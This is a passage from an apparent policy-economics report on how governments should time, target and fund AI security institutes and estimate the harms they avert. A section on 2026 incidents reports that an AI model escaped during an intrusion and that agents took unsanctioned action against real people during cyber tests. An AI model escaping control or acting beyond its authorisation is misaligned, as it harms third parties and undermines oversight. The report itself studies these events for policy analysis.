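Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Pindyck's main point is that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but the permanent loss of an ecosystem favours acting early. Which matters more depends on the case.

According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), fast learning and slow warming favour waiting to act on climate change, while slow learning and sudden tipping points favour acting early. It summarises the research as showing that the risk of irreversible damage usually outweighs the case for waiting. This does not settle the question for AI, where both learning and danger may develop quickly.

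Some AI decisions are easy to reverse. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order because it ran the model on computers it controlled. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall it, and nobody can undo a death in an AI-assisted attack. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong for biological weapons and downloadable models, but weaker for faults in a service that its owner can shut down and repair.

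A RAND model gives another reason to expect that the time to prepare will run out. Tobias Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (August 2026) starts from the fact that once one company has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware, algorithms and knowledge improve. In the model, each person or group compares the capability's value with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them find it worthwhile, and a government that wants to keep it from dangerous users has more people and groups to watch. Policing may eventually cost more than the government can sustain, even if its rules never change.

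Suppose a dangerous capability costs $64m today and the cost halves every year. A criminal group willing to pay $8m could afford it in three years. An export control that doubled the cost would delay the group by one year. Sytsma concludes that controls provide only limited time, which governments should use to build defences and to guard whatever else an attacker needs. Without the control, a government that needs three years to build a defence must start now to have it ready when the group can afford the capability. With the control, it could start up to a year later.

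That supports starting defences early, but it does not make every early test worthwhile. Testing today's best model will not stop someone from reproducing the same capability cheaply in 2030, although it may give the government earlier warning of what to defend against.

### Early effort compared with constant effort

Gan's own model deals with the timing of safety work inside an AI company, not with public budgets. The company divides its computing power, starting with 50% on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. Gan takes the 18-month transition and the 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's example, and treats them as assumptions, not estimates.

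The company may then move computing from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have received during the transition. If it keeps the safety share constant, that share can rise to 14.8%, which lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. If it starts with more than a third of its computing on safety and cuts back later, the risk falls to 51.0% for the same loss of service. When the starting risk is 25%, putting more computing into safety early lowers it to about 14%.

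Early safety work does better because knowledge gained at the start lowers the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less, because the first models are weaker and the computing is worth less to them. The first reason could also apply to a government. But the main version of the model assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and critics of early testing deny this. Gan also finds that later safety work could be better if researchers learned much more from advanced models than from early ones. The researchers' productivity would have to rise more than threefold during the transition, and even that might not be enough.

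Gan also asks how much a company loses by committing to a fixed plan before it knows how safety research works. Across ten versions of the technology, such a plan carried at most 0.15 percentage points more risk than the best fixed plan chosen with full knowledge. In three others, where safety work also made models more capable, the difference reached 5.9 points. In this model, a company gains little by waiting to learn how productive safety research is, but it is valuable to know whether the research also makes models more capable.

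### Funding in stages

A government can start small instead of building everything or nothing. Pindyck mentions the option of starting with policies of limited scope, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as distinct from both waiting and full deployment. In a pilot, the company pays a little to learn how the technology works in its own organisation and can still decide later whether to deploy it fully.

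A small start does not automatically beat waiting. If 20 of the 100 is spent now and the rest only if the threat proves serious, the small body must prevent at least 47 of harm to justify itself. That is the same ratio of harm to cost as before. The advantage comes from what the small body makes possible later. Return to the example with a one-period lead time and 300 of preventable harm in the second period, and suppose that experienced staff and working tests allow the government to expand fast enough to prevent half of it:

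| Choice | Extra expected harm prevented, compared with waiting | Extra expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Spend 20 now and expand if the threat is serious | 45 | 14 | 31 |

Starting small is the best choice here as long as the expanded body can prevent more than 38% of the second-period harm. If it could prevent only 20%, starting small would gain just 4, and the government should build everything at once. If the initial body were too small to run a useful test, the 20 spent on it would be wasted.

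A pilot counts as an option only if its cost is limited and the government is willing to stop when it ends. If ministers will renew the budget whatever the institution finds, they have already committed to the full cost. Ministers who have this capacity may also regulate too soon, an objection that Winter and Bullock take seriously. Their remedy is oversight by elected politicians, but that did not prevent the confused handling of Fable 5.

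Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on staying prepared, since even a 5% chance of success would justify the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true of an $84m centre, success would have to be worth about $1.7tn. It might be, but a benefit that large would justify almost any programme. Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* offers a more usable version of the idea, which is that governments should prefer measures that keep options open and work under many different timelines. A modest testing team meets that standard more easily than a large computing facility designed for today's models.

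### Funding that waits for an event

A legislature could approve money in advance and release it only if a specified event occurs, instead of reviewing the budget on fixed dates. Winter and Bullock suggest similar "if-then" rules for regulation, which take effect when a set condition is met. Ball has informally followed a rule of this kind. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported California's narrower AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models impressed him.

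With triggered funding, the government spends nothing extra if AI stalls and avoids a new political fight if AI keeps advancing. The weakness of this approach is that a good trigger is hard to choose. A large cyberattack is easy to recognise, but much of the harm has happened by then. A test result could give earlier warning, but the government would first need at least a small institution to run the test. A fixed threshold, such as the training cost in SB 1047, may be out of date before anything reaches it.

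The warning also has to be longer than the lead time. If an event gives one year's warning and hiring takes two years, the country is unprotected for a year even if the money arrives at once. Winter and Bullock propose a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call up in an emergency, which would shorten that gap.

An institution should not decide when its own extra funding is released. If CAISI's budget doubled whenever its tests found a dangerous model, it would have a reason to find one. Outside reviewers could confirm the result, though this would cause some delay. A permanent team large enough to run credible tests, a review every year or two, and extra money approved in advance and released only if one of a short list of events occurs seems best for most governments. They can postpone spending on expensive buildings and computers until the review, because these are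 the hardest to sell or reuse.

### Evidence that would decide the question

Several of the disputed quantities can be measured now. Governments could publish how many months each institution took, after its funding was approved, to run a test that changed a decision. Waiting is much safer if this takes six months than if it takes three years. Governments could also rerun old tests on new models to see how long each test remains informative. If tests remain informative for five years, that favours building them early, while a lifespan of under a year favours spending on staff over a large library of tests.

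The value of waiting also depends on whether governments would get information without a public institution. Officials could record what companies and private testers had told them about a model before AISI or CAISI tested it, and what the public test added. If public tests regularly added nothing, a government could rely on companies and private testers for a while.

Australia offers a partial comparison because it announced its institute two years after Britain. If it reaches the same standard of testing in less time and for less money, it will have benefited from Britain's experience by waiting. That saving would have to be weighed against any harm Australia could have prevented in those two years, which is much harder to measure.

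## The objection that the spending is poorly targeted

A government that has decided to act early still has to choose what to fund. Some critics say AI security institutions study the wrong harms or use the wrong methods. Others say AI companies should pay for the work, or that the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

### Present and extreme harms

Britain's institute originally covered some everyday harms as well as extreme ones. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reports that the institute looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and invited grant applications on these subjects. Ministers dropped bias from its remit when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

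Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals in Australia and the Netherlands. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because their software treated foreign nationality as a risk factor.

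These critics' best economic argument is that present harms are certain and often fall on poor people. The Treasury's Green Book lets analysts give extra weight to losses suffered by people on low incomes. On its standard assumption, £1 lost by someone with half the typical income counts as about £2.46. If biased automated decisions cost such people £500m a year, cutting that loss by a tenth is worth £50m, or £123m with the weighting. A £10bn attack with a 1% chance each year has an expected annual loss of £100m, so cutting that by a tenth is worth £10m. The attack would have to cost more than £123bn for the same proportional cut to be worth more than reducing the bias. Auditors could also check within a year or two whether the bias had fallen.

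The government replies that other teams handle bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, pointed to his department's work on AI assurance and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. He also said that AISI would study how criminals use AI for fraud and child sexual abuse. The complaint that AISI ignores present harm is therefore much stronger for discrimination than for fraud.

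Testing leading models would also have done little for the Dutch parents, because the fault was in the tax authority's own software. A regulator with access to that software and its results could have found the fault. This is a good reason to fund such a regulator, but not to give the job to specialists in weapons and hacking. Whether Britain's division of labour works depends on the other teams' funding, and Kyle's letter gives no figure for it.

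The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, had a different complaint about the new remit. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine military uses of AI, but warned that superficial tests could approve unsafe systems. She wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race and "speculative" existential risks has let AI companies decide how much danger the public should accept. Elected governments traditionally made that decision for technologies such as nuclear power. The paper is about military AI, but the point also applies to AISI, because somebody has to decide how much help a model may give an attacker even after a test has measured it.

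Other critics think AISI should focus less on harm of any kind. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. No single remit could satisfy all these critics, and an institute that tried to do everything they want would need several kinds of staff.

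### Can anyone compare the two kinds of harm?

In *AI as normal technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. If so, inequality, job losses, discrimination and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophes caused by AI itself. They also reject calculations that multiply the loss from an AI catastrophe by its probability. That probability cannot be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash, or calculated from a precise model, as a poker player calculates the odds of a hand.

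This is a serious objection to Jones's calculations and to Shulman and Thornley's, which rely on such probabilities. It is weaker against a break-even analysis that leaves out extinction, because there are records of past cyberattacks and industrial accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of uncertainty also gives a reason to fund research. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further study could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers thought, in early 2025, had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions on a huge scale, in the same category. If they are right, it makes sense to pay for better observations, and an institute that tests the most advanced models is one of the few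 bodies able to make them.

### Testing models or strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical argument is that controls on models cannot be the primary defence against misuse. An email scammer may ask a model to summarise a person's public profile and then to write a persuasive message. Each request is innocent on its own, and neither shows how the scammer will combine the results. A developer that blocked such requests would also block ordinary marketing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against criminals who don't use AI. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for the materials.

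They call this approach resilience and want governments to make it the centre of AI policy. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends it from potential catastrophes to more diffuse harms. The policy has some support from people who reject their view of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, calls that view "deeply wrong" but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct.

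Britain has some early results from this kind of spending. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in government computer systems. The count doesn't measure avoided harm, because attackers might never have found most of these flaws, but the systems' owners can at least confirm that each one is gone.

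According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a £70m centre will use AI to look for similar weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The centre would cover its cost if it led to the repair of 7,000 flaws that would otherwise have caused an average of £10,000 of damage each.

Disease surveillance has an even broader reach, because it can detect an outbreak whether the germ came from nature, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI model. Suppose a tenth of the expected loss from pandemics comes from AI-assisted attacks. Surveillance that cut the whole loss by 5% would do as much good as model testing that cut the AI-assisted part by half. However, surveillance helps only after people are infected, while guarding a model well might prevent the attack.

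Testing and defence can also make each other more useful. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks have an expected cost of £2bn a year. The models an institute tests are involved in 40% of the harm, and its tests lead companies to block 30% of that, but half of the blocked attackers switch to other models. Testing therefore cuts the expected cost by 6%. A defence programme cuts it by 10% on its own, or by 13% if defenders use the test results to decide which kinds of attack to prepare for.

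| Choice | Cost, £m a year | Harm prevented, £m a year | Net benefit, £m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Defence only | 130 | 200 | 70 |
| Both, with no shared information | 170 | 308 | 138 |
| Both, with test results guiding the defence | 170 | 364 | 194 |

Even if every blocked attacker found another model, the tests would be worth £60m a year to the defenders, more than they cost. But this benefit disappears if the results reach the defenders too late or don't change what they do.

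Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on AI risks, early warning systems and greater technical expertise in government, which they describe as useful whatever happens to AI. They therefore object more to relying on safeguards inside models than to having a public institute. They also wrote before the Hugging Face incident, in which the models that did the damage were still in testing and no ordinary customer had deployed them. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the models, but so might better controls at OpenAI.

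Another criticism is that institutes test the wrong thing. *Safety first?* (2024), based on the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with dozens of specialists, found that tests of a general model reveal little about the safety of products built with it. A small change to a product can override the model's safeguards, and companies can train a model on the test questions. The tests are also particularly poor at measuring effects on minority groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to test products with each industry's regulators, and to have legal powers to obtain information and block unsafe releases.

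This argument is convincing for a medical adviser or a recruitment tool, whose safety depends on who uses it and how. It is less convincing for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because that ability is dangerous in almost any product. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Andrew Strait of the Institute still called evaluations "worth investing in" as part of a wider set of measures.

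### Who should pay

techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, had asked the government to give AISI more money. techUK's *Budget Bytes* welcomed the extra £120m as a win for its members. This doesn't make the spending wasteful, but if public tests save developers money or help them sell their products, taxpayers are subsidising some very rich companies.

The subsidy matters more if the companies then do less testing themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models a similar problem within the industry. In the model, one company supplies an AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier and the firms can both pay for extra training that makes the AI safer. The supplier's training helps every firm, while each firm's own training helps only that firm.

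Each firm has a level of safety training, k_m, that is best for its profits. It counts what the supplier has already done and adds the rest:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k is the firm's own training, n is the supplier's, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's training carries over to the firm's task. If a firm wants 100 units and the supplier's work is worth 40 to it, the firm adds 60. If the supplier does more, so that its work is worth 70, the firm cuts its own to 30 and the product is no safer. The total rises only when the supplier's work is worth more than 100.

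Tsoy does not model public spending, but a free government test that did the same job could displace private tests in the same way. To break even, the $84m version of CAISI needed to cut a $1bn expected loss by 8.4%. If 40% of its effect replaced what companies would have done, its tests would have to account for a 14% cut instead.

Public work that replaces companies' own work is not a complete waste, because the companies save money. If a £5m public test lets four companies each drop a £2m test of their own, safety is unchanged but the country saves £3m, with the taxpayer paying £5m and the companies saving £8m.

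Tsoy also finds that the supplier of an AI system may spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. Competition tends to push the firms that use AI to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents gains customers from its rivals. The possible shortfall among suppliers supports AISI and CAISI's decision to focus on developers, but only for everyday errors such as bad advice, because Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk.

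A more surprising result concerns harm to consumers that firms do not pay for. One might expect the best level of safety spending to rise once an analyst counts this harm, but in Tsoy's model it can fall. Safer AI costs firms less to use, so they sell more, and the extra sales cause more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. Counting consumer harm raises the best level of spending only if

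b_c / b > a_c / (1 − a − w)

On the left, b_c is the consumer harm that training can remove, and b is the part of the firm's own cost that training can remove. On the right, a_c is the harm per sale that remains however good the training is. The term below a_c is the gap between the most any customer would pay (1 in the model) and the firm's lowest possible unit cost.

Suppose that gap is 50p on a £1 product, and training removes 1p of consumer harm for every 2p it saves the firm. The left side is then 0.5. The best level of safety spending rises if 20p of harm per sale is unavoidable, because the right side is 0.4, and falls if 30p is unavoidable, because the right side is 0.6.

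The result weakens the simple argument that any harm to outsiders justifies more safety spending. But the result depends on firms not paying for the unavoidable harm. If a tax or fine made them pay, they would sell less, and safety spending would no longer have this side effect. In the second case, people use the product too much, and reducing safety work is a poor way to fix that.

Liability is one way to make companies pay, but in Tsoy's model, moving part of the firms' existing liability to the supplier only raises the supplier's fees to cover it. New liability increases safety spending if the accidents are easy to prevent, but if they aren't, it mainly reduces profits and can reduce safety spending too. Liability also does less to prevent very large losses, because a company worth £20bn cannot pay for a £100bn disaster, so its owners have reason to worry about only a fifth of the damage.

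A fee or levy is simpler. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100m a year, and notes that drug companies and banks often pay for their regulators. A levy would also avoid some of the economic cost of taxation, which discourages some useful activity. To account for this cost, the US government's Circular A-94 suggests a supplementary analysis that adds 25% to public spending, which would raise the cost of an $84m centre to $105m. However, a flat levy small enough to be negligible for Google could still deter a small developer. A charge based on sales would be fairer, but it would raise nothing from a company that gives its models away.

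Governments could instead require developers to hire private auditors. Tsoy finds that a mandatory minimum level of safety never reduces total safety effort, and that a moderate requirement on the supplier can increase the industry's profits, but a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could collect the fee and pick the auditor, but it would need enough expertise to judge the work, so this would still require some public spending.

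*Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that large purchasers, investors and insurers reward developers that manage risk well. These groups would need reliable information about how well each developer manages risk, and public tests could provide it.

These arguments support charging developers for tests of their own products and using taxes for research that nobody can easily charge for, but none of them requires a smaller institution. The institute's independence would be safest if the law set the testing fee, so that no company could threaten to withhold it after a bad result.

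### The cost of saving a life elsewhere

Critics have compared Jones's calculation with the cost of saving lives through charity. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, recommends some charities that save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000. Jones values an American life at $10m, which is 2,000 times as much.

The comparison mixes up two different things. The $5,000 is what it costs to save a life, while the $10m is the most that Americans would pay to save one. If CAISI could save a life for $50,000, the $10m figure would make it an excellent purchase, not an expensive one. The fair comparison is between costs, and Shulman and Thornley's $400bn package provides an example:

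| Use of the money | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Package lowers the risk by 0.1 points, counting only Americans | $2.2m |
| Package lowers the risk by 0.1 points, counting everyone | $88,000 |
| Package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, counting everyone | $18,000 |
| Recommended charities | $5,000 |

Even on the more hopeful estimate, the package costs over three times as much per life saved as the charities. To match them, it would have to lower the risk by about 1.76 percentage points, nearly all of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. The evidence for the charities is also much better, because researchers can count deaths among people who did and did not receive help.

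A donor who gives every living person equal weight should therefore prefer the charities to the package as a whole, at least until the charities run out of good uses for the money. They could not spend $400bn and still save a life for every $5,000. A donor who also gives great weight to future generations might still choose the package.

The same donor might take a different view of one small institution, such as an $84m testing centre. At $5,000 a life, that money would save 16,800 people. The centre would match that by lowering the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills five in nine people worldwide by about 1 in 270,000. For a US government that counts only American lives, at $7m each, a reduction of 1 in 15 million would justify the same spending. The donor's standard is more than 50 times as strict, even though the donor also counts foreign lives.

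The two reach different answers because they have different responsibilities and alternatives. Congress spends taxpayers' money mainly to protect them, so it compares CAISI with road safety, hospitals or lower taxes. The charity comparison is more relevant to a foreign aid budget, whose purpose is to help people abroad.

A national government could still spend the money elsewhere, and it may be able to save a life there for much less than the official value of one. Suppose the next £400,000 spent on British hospitals would save one person. An AISI programme that costs £1m per life saved would pass a test based on the £2m transport value, but moving its money to the hospitals would save more than twice as many people.

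### Choosing among several catastrophes

AI security also competes for money with efforts to prevent other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear attacks. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a country may be wrong to pay for preventing several catastrophes, even when separate analyses find that preventing each one is worth the cost.

Paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people with less to spend, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Preventing it also makes the future richer on average, which lowers the value of preventing further losses. In their model, people would give up a share w of their consumption forever to avert a particular catastrophe, and averting it costs a share τ. The number η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. For each catastrophe, define

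B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is above 1, the government should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…]

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Suppose η is 2, so an extra pound is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Suppose also that the country faces three catastrophes, and that averting any one of them alone would be worth 20% of consumption and cost 15%.

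| Catastrophe averted | Most that people would pay to avert it, % of remaining consumption | Cost, % | Total gain so far, as a permanent rise in consumption, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Second | 16.7 | 15 | 8.4 |
| Third | 14.3 | 15 | 7.5 |

The government should avert two of them and accept the risk of the third, even though all three pass a separate cost-benefit test.

Choosing the projects with the highest benefit-cost ratios does not solve the problem. Suppose people would give up 50% of consumption to avert a fourth catastrophe, and averting it would cost 40% of consumption. Its ratio would be 1.25, compared with 1.33 for the others. But averting it alone would be equivalent to a 20% rise in consumption, which is better than any other combination.

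The choice also depends on values. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* describes how Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven threats, including viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. The best set of threats to avert changed with how much people dislike risk and how patient they are, so two governments with the same facts could reasonably choose different sets.

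These effects are large only when a programme is expensive. An $84m centre would cost about 0.0003% of American GDP, too little to change what the country could afford to spend on pandemics or earthquakes, so Congress can judge it separately. Congress could not judge a programme on the scale of Jones's baseline that way, because it would cost 15.8% of GDP every year.

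## How large the avoidable harm is

The calculations so far have used round numbers for the harm, such as an expected loss of $1bn a year or Jones's 1% risk of extinction. Analysts have four ways to replace these with estimates. They can extrapolate from recorded losses, work out the cost of a hypothetical disaster, ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, or split an attack into steps and assess how much AI changes each one.

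### Extrapolating from recorded losses

Cybercrime has a longer record than most of the harms that AI might increase. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), reviews 27 estimates of cybercrime's annual worldwide cost. They range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Only seven come directly from the original sources. The reviewers roughly calculated the other 20 from surveys, crime reports and payments data.

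Their best estimate is about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100bn to $1tn:

| Part of the cost | Main source | $bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and clean-up costs of businesses and public bodies | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | 200 |
| Losses of individuals | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 | 200 |
| Prevention | Market researchers' totals for security spending, halved | 100 |

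The business figure involves a good deal of judgement. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those were harmed. The worst incident cost each harmed business £8,260 on average, or about $726 when spread across every business surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, then multiply by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from British GDP to the world's. The result is a little under $180bn, which they round up.

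The tripling is a guess between two extremes. The total falls to about $60bn if each victim's worst incident was its only costly one, and rises to about $1.2tn if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average victim were as bad as the worst. Fewer than 80 large businesses gave cost data, so one very large company with unusually high losses could change the average considerably.

The American survey covered six types of crime, so the calculation of individuals' losses divides the survey's figure by 30%, the share of all cybercrime against individuals that those types made up in 2019. But the study reports that this share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Dividing by 14% would raise individuals' losses to about $440bn and the total to about $740bn, which is still inside the stated range.

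Crime reports are also hard to use, because we don't know what share of their losses victims report. Victims reported $16.6bn of losses to the FBI in 2024. Assuming losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the world lost about $630bn if victims reported 10% of their losses, and about $70bn if they reported 90%.

Databases of known incidents have the opposite fault, because they mostly contain severe ones. In one 2018 model, RAND took the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 such incidents and applied it to whole industries, which gave a total of $22.5tn, more than a fifth of world GDP. In another version, RAND treated every asset, including cornfields, as exposed to attack. RAND was estimating what attacks could destroy, so quoting these totals as yearly losses misuses them.

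The most quoted estimates of cybercrime's cost are often the hardest to check. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) gives a forecast of $10.5tn for 2025 from Cybersecurity Ventures, a company that publishes cybersecurity news and research. NIST notes that most estimates, including widely cited ones, lack technical details on how the data were collected or analysed.

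For an AI security institution, the losses that AI adds matter more than total losses. On the $500bn estimate, a 20% increase would cost another $100bn a year, yet Lukosiute and colleagues think nobody could detect it in the existing data. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third between 2023 and 2024, but the totals alone don't show how much of the rise came from AI, cryptocurrency fraud or more frequent reporting. Extrapolating from past losses also leaves out any kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

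### The incidents of 2026

Public records of AI incidents describe many events but very few losses. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, OpenAI's model escaped during the Hugging Face intrusion through an unknown flaw in a program that stores software packages. Weeks later, AISI reported 19 cases in which AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during cyber tests. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running without its cyber safeguards.

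Nobody appears to have published a monetary estimate for any of these events, but one could be built up from its components. If 50 engineers spent two weeks on a clean-up, their time would cost about $0.7m at the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress allows for a technical employee. Lost business and the cost of customers' own checks would add to that. The number of engineers and the two weeks are invented, and a company would need to disclose the actual figures for a real estimate.

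The cost of another 2026 incident, in which AI agents accessed a Medicare portal, would be harder to estimate. If nobody copied or misused patients' data, the main cost is the investigation. If someone did, the resulting fraud might appear years later at a bank that has no reason to connect it with the portal.

A near miss is evidence about the probability of harm, so an appraisal should not count the damage it could have caused as a loss. Suppose agents break into outside systems 20 times a year, and one break-in in 200 would cause $1bn of damage. The expected loss is then $100m a year. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how often break-ins happen, but hardly any about how many would cause damage on that scale. Calculating a rate from AISI's 19 cases would also require the number of tests in which agents had the opportunity to misbehave. Those cases happened during testing,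 so if a public institute ran the tests, its appraisal should count any damage as a cost.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classes an event as a "deviation" if it causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. Without loss figures, nobody can show that any 2026 incident passed that threshold.

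Counting incidents is not a good substitute for measuring harm. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* points out that the main incident databases rely on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards. A rising count may therefore only mean that more people are looking for incidents.

### Costing a hypothetical disaster

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5tn over five years, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the estimate ranges from $2.2tn in the mildest scenario to $16tn in the most extreme.

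These are the losses if the attack happens. At a probability of 1% a year, the expected loss is $35bn a year, and at 0.1% it is $3.5bn. An analyst must also estimate how much of that probability is due to AI. Claims data would do little to check the total, since insurers collected only about $9.2bn in cyber premiums worldwide in 2022, under 0.3% of the loss in the scenario.

Lloyd's measures the damage in lost GDP, which leaves out much of the harm when people die. It puts the cost of a human pandemic at $13.6tn by the same method, close to the $13.8tn that the International Monetary Fund expected Covid to cost the world in lost output by the end of 2024. Yet David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States alone $16tn. Less than half of their figure is lost output, and the rest is the cost of early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health.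 Analysts who use one method for pandemic losses and another for cyber losses may therefore rank the two threats wrongly.

A damage scenario is more useful when it describes the physical events behind the dollar figure. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026, describes what a $100bn attack would require. About 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, a disruption 10,000 times greater than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The attackers would need to coordinate strikes on dozens to hundreds of targets. A $10bn attack looks considerably easier. An official who had used a $100bn loss in a break-even calculation might reasonably assign that loss a lower probability after reading the paper.

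RAND's smaller scenarios of AI incidents stay closer to recorded events, so they need less guesswork about size, though not about frequency.

### Asking experts for a probability

Most estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe come from surveys. The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, which 2,778 people answered in late 2023. They put three versions of a question about human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to different groups:

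| Cause and period | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from advances in AI overall, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

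In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) debated each other's estimates for months. In its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If we value 340 million American lives at $7m each and spread the risk evenly over the period, the expected loss to the United States is about $915bn a year using the experts' figure and $115bn using the superforecasters'.

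The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate was a few per cent when people were asked for a percentage, as is usual. It fell below 1 in 10 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples of rare events. By the same arithmetic, the first median implies an expected loss of more than $600bn a year, and the second about $3m a year or less. The larger loss would justify almost any budget for CAISI, while the smaller would not justify its present $15m even if CAISI removed the whole risk.

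The forecasters' accuracy so far does not show which group to believe. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but when the institute checked the questions whose outcomes were known, it found no clear relationship between a forecaster's accuracy and their estimate of long-run risk.

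Multiplying the researchers' 5% estimate by the value of every life would also repeat a weakness of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because people might survive "disempowerment".

### Following an attack step by step

Experts may do better with smaller questions. A model of an attack can estimate the expected yearly loss as

R = N × a × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, a is the attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. An analyst estimates R without AI, changes whichever factors AI would affect, and takes the difference.

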